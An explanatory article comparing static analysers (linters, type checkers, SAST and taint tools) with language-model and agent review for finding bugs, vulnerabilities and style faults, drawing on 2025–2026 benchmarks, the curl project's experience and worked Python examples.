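# Using static analysis with language models to check generated code and structured files

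## How static analysers and language models check code

Static analysis means examining source code or a structured data file without running it. A static analyser is a program that does this by fixed rules. Linters, type checkers and security scanners are all static analysers, and developers run them in their editors and in the automated pipelines that test each change to a program. Each problem an analyser reports is called an alert, which includes a rule and a line number.

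Large language models can check the same files through model review, in which a model reads the code as text and reports problems in prose. Models also write much of the code that now needs checking. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, describe a growing share of generated code, often insecure, entering production pipelines with less human review. Analysers and models tend to make different mistakes, which is the main reason for trying to combine them.

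### What each analyser reads and reports

The Python function below answers a web request with the number of orders a buyer has placed. It contains three faults. The variable `row` should be `rows`, the last line adds a number to a piece of text, and the database query includes whatever the visitor typed.

```python
import sqlite3
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)


@app.route("/orders")
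def count_orders() -> str:
    buyer = request.args.get("buyer")
    cursor = sqlite3.connect("shop.db").cursor()
    cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE buyer = '%s'" % buyer)
    rows = cursor.fetchall()
    total = len(row)
    return "Orders: " + total
```

Every code analyser starts with some form of parser, which turns the text into an abstract syntax tree, a nested structure of statements and expressions. A missing bracket would stop the parser with a syntax error, but it accepts this file because all three faults are grammatical Python.

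A formatter changes only a file's layout. Black, a formatter for Python, rewrites spacing and line breaks, then checks that the new text still yields an equivalent syntax tree. It does not fix any of the three faults.

A linter reports style faults and common mistakes, mostly by matching patterns. The linter Ruff has a rule against undefined names because, according to Astral's *undefined-name (F821)*, they will probably crash the program with a `NameError`. The rule flags only `row` in the function.

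A type checker, such as mypy for Python, works out what kind of value each expression holds and whether the operations on it make sense. The built-in `len` always returns an integer, so `total` is an integer, and the last line produces the alert `Unsupported operand types for + ("str" and "int")`. The undefined name also produces an alert, since mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* includes a check for names without a definition. However, according to mypy's *Common issues and solutions*, the tool skips any function that has no type annotations, so even `2 + 'a'` produces no alert there. Removing `-> str` from the function's header would therefore remove the alert on the last line without fixing the fault.

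Schema validators check data files rather than code, comparing each file with a schema, a formal description of the fields and types it must have. Suppose the schema requires `total`, the number of orders a buyer placed, to be an integer. A file with `"total": "3"` fails because the quotation marks make the value text. If the buyer placed three orders, a file with `"total": 7` still passes because 7 is an integer. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is generating the file, a technique called constrained decoding.

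The remaining flaw is the SQL injection, which lets a visitor change what the database command does by sending a quotation mark followed by SQL. SAST (static application security testing) tools look for such flaws in different ways. Rule *B608* in Bandit, a SAST tool for Python, matches strings that resemble SQL and that the program assembles from parts. A match gives a low-confidence alert, or a medium-confidence one if it is inside a call to `execute`, as in the function above. The rule does not check where the inserted value came from, so it would give the same alert if `buyer` were a constant that the programmer had typed in.

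Taint analysis traces untrusted input from where it enters the program (the source) to an operation where it could do harm (the sink). A syntax tree is not enough for this, so the analyser also builds a data-flow graph. *About data flow analysis*, a page in GitHub's CodeQL documentation, explains how the two differ. Nodes in the data-flow graph carry values at run time, and an edge joins two nodes when a value may pass from one to the other. An `if` statement has a node in the syntax tree but not in the data-flow graph, because it carries no value. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays unchanged. Taint analysis adds edges to values derived from it, so after `y = x + 1` an untrusted `x` makes `y` untrusted too.

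In the order-counting function, the source is `request.args.get`, which GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) also uses as its example of untrusted input. The taint passes into `buyer`, through the `%` operator into the query string, and then into `cursor.execute`, the sink. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents the CodeQL query that reports such paths. It recommends passing the value to the database library as a separate parameter, which keeps it out of the command text. The misnamed `row` comes after the sink and does not break the path.

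This path stays inside one function, so a local analysis finds it. If the database call were in a helper function, CodeQL would need global analysis, which also follows values between functions and through object properties but takes more time and memory. The same method can trace secrets leaving a program, with a function that creates a private key as the source and a public broadcast as the sink. Marquer, Bianculli and Briand (2026) point out in *SAGA* that some leaks have no sink. For example, if a program chooses a branch based on each bit of a secret key, an attacker may recover the key by timing the program.

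| Check | Misnamed `row` | Text plus integer | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Formatter | no alert | no alert | no alert |
| Linter rule F821 | alert | no alert | no alert |
| Type checker | alert | alert, given annotations | no alert |
| Schema validator | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Pattern rule B608 | no alert | no alert | alert, whatever the origin of the value |
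| Taint query | no alert | no alert | alert, with the path from request to database |

### Why analysers make mistakes

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any property of its behaviour that some programs have and others lack. This result is known as Rice's theorem. Whether a visitor's input can reach the database is such a property, so designers of static analysers have to choose between missing some real flaws and reporting some false ones, and most practical tools do some of both.

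Static analysers also report false positives when they trade precision for speed. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives a Java example in which a program stores a visitor's input in a map under one key, fetches a harmless constant from the same map under another key, and runs a system command with the constant. The program is safe, but CodeQL and Semgrep, another SAST tool, both report a command injection. They record that tainted data went into the map and that data came out, without tracking each key separately. Finer tracking would remove this false positive, but it is slow over millions of lines of code, so large companies often accept less precision to keep the analysis fast.

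Other mistakes come from the lists of functions that people write into the rules. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) reports both missed flaws and false positives. A popular Python library has a function `to_markdown` that opens the file at whatever path it receives. Neither CodeQL nor Bandit has it on its list of file-reading functions, so both miss a real flaw in which a visitor chooses the path. In another program, a function named `allowed_file` checks an uploaded file's name before the file is saved, but CodeQL does not recognise the check as a safeguard and reports a false positive. A longer list would help in each case, though somebody has to keep it up to date as libraries change. Broader rules would catch more flaws without that work, but they would also produce more false positives.

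### Review by a language model

The simplest form of model review is a single prompt that contains the code and an instruction to find problems. Given the order-counting function, a current model would very probably report all three faults in one answer. It might add a fourth that none of the rules above covers, which is that the code doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see that buyer's orders.

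A whole program is harder to review this way. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which models gave uneven attention to different parts of a long input, and others in which splitting a program into pieces lost the connections between them. Larger input limits only partly reduce the problem of uneven attention. A model given a single prompt also has to judge whatever code someone selected for it, and cannot open the file that defines a suspicious function.

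An agent works in a loop. The model reads what it has, chooses what to search for or which file to open, calls a tool to do so and reads the result, repeating these steps until it is ready to report. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) used a typical arrangement, in which four review agents read and search the repository and a fifth fixes the problems they report.

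The software around the model, called its harness, supplies its tools and standing instructions, and these instructions can act much like a rule set. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from VulnBench 2.0, its benchmark of 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. The built-in security review in Claude Code, a coding agent, excludes one class of flaw and tells the model to report two others only at extremely high confidence. Of the 20 vulnerabilities in those three classes, the model found 9 with the built-in instructions and 16 with an ordinary audit prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large, and a user who hasn't read the built-in prompt would have no reason to expect it.

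### Repeatability, cost, builds and intent

An analyser normally gives the same alerts when it runs the same rules on the same code. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran the SAST tool Snyk Code and five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Snyk Code gave the same output every time. The models were mostly consistent on flaws that Snyk Code also reported, with 134 of those 158 findings appearing in all five runs, but 80 of their 161 other findings appeared in only one run. Snyk develops Snyk Code, and the study used the tool's alerts as its reference list, so the results can show how consistent the findings were but not which were correct.

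Studies of other systems report similar results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of the image library Pillow, in which fixed rules selected candidate lines and an agent judged them. The rules selected the same candidates every time. Of the 243 findings the agent reported across the scans, 56 appeared in all ten and 55 in only one. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three runs, although Gemini came close.

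The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, but setting it to zero does not always make a model's output repeatable. Lunghi and colleagues got identical output at temperature zero from a model on their own server, but not from models they reached through a provider's interface. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that agents magnify any remaining variation, because one different tool call changes everything that follows it.

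Static analysers and language models also differ sharply in speed and price. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications of VulnBench 2.0 in 8 minutes, while the comparable AI configurations took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. Providers also charge for model review by the token, and the bill is hard to predict from the size of a change. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues ran their agents over 465 proposed changes and compared token use with CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10. For changes of equal size, each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Agents took more turns to review poorly structured code but didn't write more comments on it. The size of the files they had to read seems to account for much of this.

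A language model can read code in almost any condition, including a fragment or a file that does not compile, but a static analyser usually needs at least a file that parses. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard generated programs that did not parse, because the analyser reports nothing on them and they would have counted as clean. Some tools need more than a file that parses. GitHub's *About CodeQL* explains that for compiled languages the tool watches the normal build and copies each source file as the compiler processes it, while for interpreted languages such as Python it works directly on the source.

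The last difference is that a language model can use the specification, comments and function names as evidence of what the programmer meant. A pattern rule matches code whether or not the task calls for it. For instance, Semgrep has a rule against servers that accept connections on every network address, and it raises an alert even when the specification requires this. Pattern rules also cannot find a missing authorisation check, because the code contains no record of who should have access.

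Names can also mislead a language model. One of the small JavaScript applications that Tal and colleagues tested builds an SQL string from user input and passes it to a function called `dbQuery`, which prints the string and returns an empty list. The application has no database, and Snyk Code correctly reported no SQL injection. The models reported one in all 25 runs, which shows that a repeatable result can still be wrong.

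### Precision, recall and rare bugs

Experiments on both kinds of checker count true positives (TP, reported problems that are real), false positives (FP, reported problems that are not) and false negatives (FN, real problems that the checker missed). Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the checker reported. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

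precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common bugs are as well as on the checker. For example, a detector might flag 90% of faulty functions and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If half of 10,000 functions are faulty, it flags 4,500 faulty functions and 250 sound ones, for a precision of 95%. If 1% are faulty, which is closer to what a team scanning working code would face, it flags 90 faulty functions and 495 sound ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to 15%, and someone reading the alerts will discard more than five for each real bug. To reach 50% precision with 1% of functions faulty, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of sound functions.

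A much better detector can also report more false positives than real vulnerabilities when few functions are vulnerable. Marquer and colleagues report that their analyser, SAGA, found all 108 known Python vulnerabilities in their test and correctly passed 99.15% of clean cases. If those rates held for 10,000 functions of which ten were vulnerable, SAGA would report the ten along with about 85 false positives. The false positive rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false positive in the test.

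A checker's score means little unless the reader knows what share of the test set is vulnerable. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of a checker that never reports anything, which is 99% accurate when one sample in a hundred is vulnerable. *AEGIS* (2026) calculates that flagging every function in a test set of 435 vulnerable and 435 repaired functions gives a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67.

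F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which *RealVuln* (2026) argues is wrong for production security, where an attacker needs only one missed flaw. It proposes F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. When 1% of functions are faulty, the detector above scores 0.26 on F1 and 0.61 on F3. Which score is fairer depends on who has to read the 495 false positives. *RealVuln* acknowledges that equal weights may suit checks during development, where noisy alerts reduce developers' trust.

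### Four ways of combining them

The most direct way to deal with the many false positives is triage, in which the analyser runs first with its broad rules and a model then decides which alerts are real. Xiong and Zhang give an agent the alert and access to the code. Since the model only removes alerts, triage can raise precision but can't find flaws that the analyser missed, and it may remove alerts about real flaws.

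A model can also do the review itself, with access to the analyser's findings. In one configuration of VulnBench 2.0, the agent had to call Snyk Code once during each review. It could also report flaws that Snyk Code had not found, so this arrangement can in principle improve recall as well.

When a model has written the code, the analyser's alerts can go back to that model for repair. In this feedback loop, the model revises the program and the analyser checks it again until no alerts remain or a budget runs out. The aim here is better code, and an empty list of alerts is only indirect evidence of that.

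Finally, a model can write new rules for the analyser. The model's computation then happens mostly at the start, and the finished rules take as little computation to run as any others and give equally repeatable results. Wang and colleagues considered this design for their own system but rejected it, arguing that some vulnerabilities do not fit rigid rules and that someone must verify the model's rules before using them.

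## Finding bugs and vulnerabilities: analysers and models compared

Several research groups have compared the problems that analysers and language models find in the same code, and the groups' main results differ widely. For example, Snyk Code found 17% of the known vulnerabilities in one benchmark and 82% in another. Much of the variation comes from the choice of code and the rules for deciding when a tool has found a problem.

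### Studies in which models found more

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three analysers with three models on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, secrets written into the code, weak encryption and outdated dependencies. A script joined each project's files into one prompt and sent it to each model. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.80, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 each reached 0.75. Snyk Code scored 0.55, CodeQL 0.39 and SonarQube 0.26. The models scored higher because they had higher recall. However, they often gave the wrong line or column, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest share of false positives.

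The test conditions suited the models. Each project was only 3,500 to 5,500 characters long, about two printed pages, so a model could read all of it at once. The code also averaged at least one vulnerability per 900 characters, and high precision is easier to reach when faults are this common.

*RealVuln*, from March 2026, used larger programs and let the models work as agents. Its 26 Python web applications, which their developers made vulnerable on purpose for teaching and hacking contests, contain 676 labelled vulnerabilities. They also contain 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one trap, a login function passes user input to a database library that keeps it out of the SQL text. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall of 50% and a precision of 79%. The three analysers did much worse:

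| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 79% |
| Semgrep | 18% | 21% |
| Snyk Code | 17% | 28% |
| SonarQube | 7% | 61% |

Even on SQL injection, which taint analysis is designed to find, recall was 95% for the general-purpose models and 32% for the analysers.

Some of that gap may come from the choice of applications. They are public and older than the models, so the models' training data may have included their flaws. The labels also put the analysers at a disadvantage by counting a missing login check as a vulnerability even where the teaching application omits it on purpose.

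Kolega.Dev, the company behind the benchmark, sells one of the scanners tested. Its scanner came first on F3, the recall-weighted score that *RealVuln* recommends, with 81% recall and 39% precision. It came sixth on F1, where Sonnet 4.6 came first. Kolega.Dev published its labels and every scanner's output, so others can recalculate the ranking.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* used four WordPress plugins rather than teaching applications. Their vulnerabilities became public in September and October 2025, and two of the plugins had more than 330,000 lines of PHP. Six models analysed each plugin three times with each of five prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 63% of its attempts, and the other five models in 35% to 48%. Semgrep, with its free rules for PHP and WordPress, raised 19 alerts but found none of the four known vulnerabilities, though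 custom rules might have done better. More than 1,600 other findings, most of them from the models, went unchecked for lack of time, so the experiment did not measure precision.

### When an analyser's alerts are the answer key

Some studies use an analyser's own alerts as the list of correct answers. Tal and colleagues did this in VulnBench JS 1.0 with Snyk Code's 44 alerts, so Snyk Code has 100% recall and precision by construction. The best model configuration's F1 of 75% measures its agreement with Snyk Code, and a model lost precision whenever it reported a real flaw that Snyk Code had missed.

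This seems to have happened in a to-do list application, where one function deletes an item by joining the text `DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = ` to an identifier. All 25 model runs reported an SQL injection there, and the scoring program counted every report as wrong. Tal and colleagues, who work for Snyk, think the models were probably right and that Snyk Code has a gap in its detection.

The same application contains several instances of path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor choose which file the program opens or deletes. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort missed every instance that Snyk Code flagged, in all five runs. Tal and colleagues observe that the model tended to report a few representative problems rather than every place where a pattern recurred. A taint query checks every data-flow path by the same rule, even when the results are repetitive.

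In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) treated Bandit's alerts as the correct answers and judged models much more harshly. They ran small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on a gaming laptop. Their program, which they call an agent, sent each file to the model in a separate prompt. Bandit had raised 41 alerts of medium or high severity across three Python projects, with 37 in the security tool Fail2ban, four in a habit-tracking application and none in the third project. The highest recall for any model was 0.25, equivalent to one of the four alerts in the habit-tracking application. No model exceeded 0.03 on Fail2ban. Recall is undefined for the third project because it had no such alerts, although the paper records it as zero.

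Nobody confirmed that Bandit's 41 alerts were real vulnerabilities. Many came from general patterns, such as starting another program through a shell, which a reviewer might rightly judge harmless in context. The models' low recall is therefore partly disagreement with Bandit. Other failures do not depend on whether Bandit was right. The models invented file names and line numbers, and reported the constant `calendar.MONDAY` as a secret in the code. The false positive rates are hard to use because the paper gives 49% to 90% in its text and 14% to 89% in its table. The experiment is good evidence against using these small models in this way, but it provides little evidence about larger models that can search a repository.

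### VulnBench 2.0

For VulnBench 2.0, Tal and colleagues built a reference set of 108 vulnerabilities without using any tool's alerts. The vulnerabilities fall into 14 classes, and 62 of them involve data that passes between files. Some were already in demonstration applications, and the researchers planted others with the help of AI models. They recorded the path from source to sink for each vulnerability and checked that an exploit worked.

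A report counted only if it named the right vulnerability class and, for most vulnerabilities, located both the source and the sink to within two lines. Seven configurations gave enough detail for this comparison: Snyk Code, three set-ups of Claude Code's security review and three of Codex Security, OpenAI's security agent. Each ran once on every application.

Snyk Code matched 89 vulnerabilities, and the best AI configuration, Claude Code with Opus 5 at very high effort, matched 85. They had 73 in common, leaving 16 that only Snyk Code matched and 12 that only Opus 5 matched. Two equally good tools would split 28 disagreements at least this unevenly more than half the time (McNemar's test, p = 0.57), so the benchmark doesn't justify ranking one above the other.

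Together they matched 101 of the 108, and none of the other five configurations found anything outside that 101. The best pair without Snyk Code reached only 89, the same number that Snyk Code reached alone. The counts by class show where the two differed:

| Class of vulnerability | Total | Only Snyk Code | Only Opus 5 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 19 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
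| Path traversal | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Command injection | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 13 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Open redirect (the site sends visitors to an attacker's address) | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery (the server fetches an address the attacker chose) | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prototype pollution (input alters objects that a whole JavaScript program shares) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure deserialisation (the program rebuilds objects from untrusted data) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
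| Code injection | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Template injection | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regular-expression denial of service (input makes a text search extremely slow) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Improper type validation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mass assignment (a visitor sets fields that the form was not meant to change) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Insecure direct object reference (a visitor opens someone else's record) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
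| **All** | **108** | **16** | **12** | **7** |

Nine of the 16 vulnerabilities that only Snyk Code found are open redirects, prototype pollution or regular-expression denial of service, the three classes that Claude Code's built-in instructions exclude or restrict. Opus 5 was also run with an ordinary audit prompt. On the 19 applications where that run finished, it found 93 of 105 vulnerabilities and Snyk Code found 87. Together they found 98, so Snyk Code added only five. Much of what Snyk Code added in the main experiment therefore made up for the restrictions in Claude Code's instructions.

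Opus 5 did better than Snyk Code on authorisation flaws, finding all three cases of mass assignment and insecure direct object reference, while Snyk Code found none. Three cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the result fits the difficulty analysers have with missing authorisation checks.

The results also depended on whether a vulnerability stayed within one file. Snyk Code matched 40 of the 46 that did, and Opus 5 matched 32. Of the 62 in which data crossed between files, Snyk Code matched 49 and Opus 5 matched 53. In five vulnerabilities, text passed from server code into a web page and ran there as a script. Snyk Code found none of these and Opus 5 found two.

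The AI configurations also found flaws that the researchers had not known about. Tal and colleagues examined 15 problems that several AI configurations had reported and Snyk Code had not. They confirmed seven new vulnerabilities in the benchmark's classes by exploiting them in the running applications. Six of the seven pass through third-party code. In one, a visitor's choice of sort order reaches the database through a library that builds SQL queries, so a reviewer has to know how the library treats that value. Snyk later updated a rule but could then detect only one of the seven.

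Using both tools also means reading more reports, 539 in total to get all 101 matches. Snyk Code raised 425 alerts, of which 89 matched a reference vulnerability. Most of the rest were in classes the benchmark does not score, including 195 alerts about passwords and other credentials in the code, and some of those may be real problems. Within the scored classes, precision was 69% for Snyk Code and 81% for Opus 5.

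### How scoring, rules and prompts change the results

Snyk Code's recall on deliberately vulnerable web applications was 17% in *RealVuln* and 82% in VulnBench 2.0. The two benchmarks use different applications and count different flaws. *RealVuln* labels missing authentication as well as injection flaws. Nearly all the flaws in VulnBench 2.0 are paths from a source to a sink, which suits taint analysis, and its names for classes of flaws follow Snyk Code's vocabulary.

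In each case, the vendor's own product ranked first on the vendor's preferred score. This doesn't necessarily imply bad faith, since people who build a scanner are likely to think first of the flaws they designed it to find.

Tal and colleagues describe possible biases towards both Snyk Code and the models. Some of their prompts for planting vulnerabilities contained examples from a Snyk database, which could help Snyk Code. Claude and GPT models planted some of the flaws that models from the same families later had to find, which could help the models. When the researchers removed five applications that Snyk had used in product demonstrations, the result hardly changed. Snyk Code had 74 matches out of 87, and Opus 5 had 72.

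The required accuracy of the line number had a larger effect. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol named the correct file for 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities but matched only 34 under the two-line rule. It often pointed to the start of a function, several lines above the dangerous call. A ten-line allowance, which *RealVuln* uses, would raise its total to 71 and leave Snyk Code's unchanged. Tal and colleagues argue that developers need the exact line. A person reading the explanation might find the right call anyway, but an automatic repair program could easily change the wrong one.

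An AI scanner also cannot find flaws in code that its model is never given. DeepSec, another scanner in VulnBench 2.0, uses fixed rules to choose which files to give the model. It selected at least one of the files involved for only 56 of the 108 vulnerabilities. An agent from GitHub's Security Lab was similarly limited in the *RealVuln* test. It examined three to five categories of threat in each application and found fewer than 8% of the vulnerabilities, although 61% of its reports were correct.

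Telling a model which class of vulnerability to look for can help if the class is the right one. In the WordPress experiment, prompts that named the class generally did better than open-ended ones, while longer and more detailed instructions made little difference. A team could repeat such a prompt for each common class, though this would take more runs.

### A check in the wrong order

Some flaws are hard for an analyser to find even when it traces the data perfectly. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks a redirect address before decoding it. The Python function below, which should send visitors only to other pages on the same site, makes this mistake.

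```python
import re
from urllib.parse import unquote
from flask import abort, redirect

def send_on(address: str):
    # One slash, then a character that is not a slash
    if not re.fullmatch(r"/[\w%][\w%/.-]*", address):
        abort(400)
    return redirect(unquote(address))
```

The pattern accepts `/account` and rejects `//evil.example`, which a browser would treat as the address of another site. But it also accepts `/%2Fevil.example`, where `%2F` is an encoded slash. `unquote` then turns this into `//evil.example`, and the visitor ends up on the attacker's site. Decoding the address before checking it would fix the flaw.

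A taint rule can easily trace `address` to `redirect`, but the result depends on how the rule handles the check. If it treats any such check as a safeguard, it misses the flaw. If it ignores the check, it raises an alert here but also on correct code that decodes before checking. Someone could write a rule for decoding after a check, but many other operations can undo a check too. Open redirects in general are not hard for taint analysis, and Snyk Code matched all 11 in VulnBench 2.0.

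A model can instead try to work out which addresses pass the pattern and what each becomes after decoding. An agent that can run code can also test those addresses. OpenAI says Codex Security does this by extracting a small piece of the program and testing it with many inputs. OpenAI also cites a 2024 vulnerability in Express, a JavaScript web framework, where malformed addresses got past common checks in a similar way. OpenAI, which sells Codex Security, argues for the agent's design in the post but gives no detection rates.

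Models can also rely too readily on a safeguard in the code. One of the four WordPress plugins escapes a visitor's text, which should stop a browser from running it as a script, but then alters the escaped text in a way that makes an attack possible again. According to *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, none of the six models found this vulnerability in 90 attempts. In the reasoning logs, models that reached the code dismissed the danger because the input was already escaped. The vulnerable feature is also off by default, which may have led some models to skip it. Newer models may do better, but a model that can follow such reasoning won't necessarily do so during a review.

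### Agreement between repeated runs

The number of one-off findings in VulnBench JS 1.0 varied widely among the five model configurations. Tal and colleagues recorded only five findings outside the reference set from Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort, and each appeared at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same effort produced 60 such findings, 37 of which appeared only once. A developer using Sonnet would therefore have received a noticeably different list each time.

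The WordPress researchers measured whether three runs with the same prompt and plugin agreed on the known vulnerability. All three agreed in 95% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% for GPT-5.4, 75% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, and 50% for the two Qwen models. Runs also counted as agreeing when all three missed the vulnerability, which happened more often with Gemini than with any other model. MiniMax found the known vulnerability in 50%, 35% and 60% of cases in its three rounds. It came close to Opus 4.6 in the first round but only equalled Qwen in the second, so a single round could have given a very different impression of MiniMax.

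Repeating a review can find some of the flaws that one run misses. If a model has an even chance of finding a flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, three runs have a 7 in 8 chance of finding it at least once. Repetition does not help with a flaw that the model misjudges every time, as in the plugin with the escaped text. Each run also adds its false positives to the list.

This uncertainty affects VulnBench 2.0, where each AI configuration ran only once. A second run of Opus 5 might have found some of the 16 vulnerabilities that only Snyk Code matched, and might have missed some of the 12 that Opus 5 contributed. The total of 101 is sound for those runs but could change in another set.

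### The curl project

The benchmarks mostly use known or planted flaws. Results from curl, a program for transferring data over networks, show what AI tools can still find in mature code that analysers have checked for years. Curl has about 176,000 lines of C and more than 20 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has described the results in a series of posts.

In *A new breed of analyzers*, from autumn 2025, Stenberg explains that the project runs CodeQL, Coverity, clang-tidy and other analysers continuously and deals with every alert. The security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The list led to about 50 fixes. The rest included some false positives and many issues that the maintainers disagreed with or thought too minor to fix. Within weeks, further lists from Rogers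 and from Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE brought the total to more than 400.

Stenberg thinks one main reason for the new findings was that the AI tool did not need to build the code. Curl supports too many combinations of operating systems and optional libraries for anyone to build them all, so some of its code had received little or no automatic checking.

Other findings depended on knowledge from outside the code. In TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, a client should accept data only from the server address that first answered it. The AI tool reported that curl accepted packets from other addresses, which would let an attacker insert content. It also found a comment that called an argument optional when the function would crash without it. Stenberg warns that because the tool uses comments, an outdated one can mislead it.

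Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes to curl by May 2026, and that probably a dozen or more of their findings were confirmed vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model then used it to scan curl for the project, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false positives.

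Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not much better than the earlier AI tools, but that AI analysers in general were significantly better than traditional ones at finding security flaws. He acknowledged that the earlier AI tools had more and easier bugs to find. Conventional analysers had likewise checked curl before the AI tools did, so the fixes show what AI tools could add afterwards, but not how many of curl's older bugs the AI tools would have found on their own.

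After the Mythos scan, according to AISLE (2026), a flood of reports led to 18 published vulnerabilities in a single curl release, a record for the project. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE's own system then produced 29 reports, and that within days curl's maintainers had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. AISLE sells this system and has an interest in the comparison, but the maintainers decided which reports were valid. The empty results from two strong scanners were therefore poor evidence that the code had no vulnerabilities.

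The next release, due on 14 October, had fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Later that month the project was receiving about ten new reports a day (Stenberg's weekly report, 24 October 2026). It had earlier stopped paying for vulnerability reports, partly because AI-written reports described invented bugs. By October the reports had improved, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called them typically accurate, though much too wordy.

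Deciding whether a bug is also a vulnerability remains difficult. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes AI as "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in one message on 5 November. The service rated 44 of them as low severity and one as medium, and it also listed 23 ordinary bugs. The October slides give an estimate of hours to days to assess one report, so checking the 45 claims would take a small team several days to months.

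## Checking style, formatting and structured data

Style guides and schemas state most of their requirements exactly, so a reported style or format fault is usually easier to confirm or reject than a reported vulnerability. Static analysers check these exact requirements well. But checking the values in a data file, or whether code follows a style guide's rules about names and comments, depends on what the text means.

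### Style rules for code

A program can check many style rules by counting or matching characters, such as the maximum length of a line or the space after a comma. A formatter such as Black rewrites the layout automatically, so nobody has to report layout faults. Language models are less suited to these rules, probably in part because they process text as tokens, which are often several characters long, so the length of a line is not directly available to them. A 2024 master's thesis by Ella Dodor compared linters with models on Python and Java. According to the summary in *Checkstyle+* (Dodor and Lopes, 2025), the linters were more accurate overall, and the models missed many simple faults in indentation and white space. The models did better on rules that involve natural language.

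The Python function below follows every layout rule.

```python
def active_users(users):
    # Keep users who logged in during the last 30 days
    return [user for user in users if user.days_since_login > 30]
```

A linter can require a comment and check that the function's name is in lower case, but it cannot detect that the function returns the inactive users. A model can report that the comment contradicts the comparison, though these three lines don't show which one is wrong.

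In Dodor and Lopes's tool, the Java linter Checkstyle still checks spacing, line length and imports, while Gemini 2.5 Pro checks nine rules from Google's Java style guide, seven about names and two about documentation comments. They ran Checkstyle alone and the combined tool on 380 Java programs from programming contests. The programs contained 1,436 violations of the nine rules.

| Tool | Violations found | Violations missed | False positives | Average time per file |
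|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 1,052 | 384 | 2 | 0.9 seconds |
| Checkstyle+ | 1,434 | 2 | 1 | 47 seconds |

Many of the names that Checkstyle missed run several words together. The style guide requires `checkPerfectSquare`, but Checkstyle accepts `checkperfectsquare` because it cannot detect where one English word ends and the next begins. A dictionary would help with that name, but less with `buflen`, short for "buffer length".

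Checkstyle also missed violations that did not depend on meaning. For example, it accepted `MOD`, written in the capitals reserved for constants, as the name of a field that was not a constant. A program can check this from the field's declaration, and a team could write a rule for it or have a model write one. The 384 misses therefore result from both gaps in Checkstyle's existing rules and limits on what rules can do.

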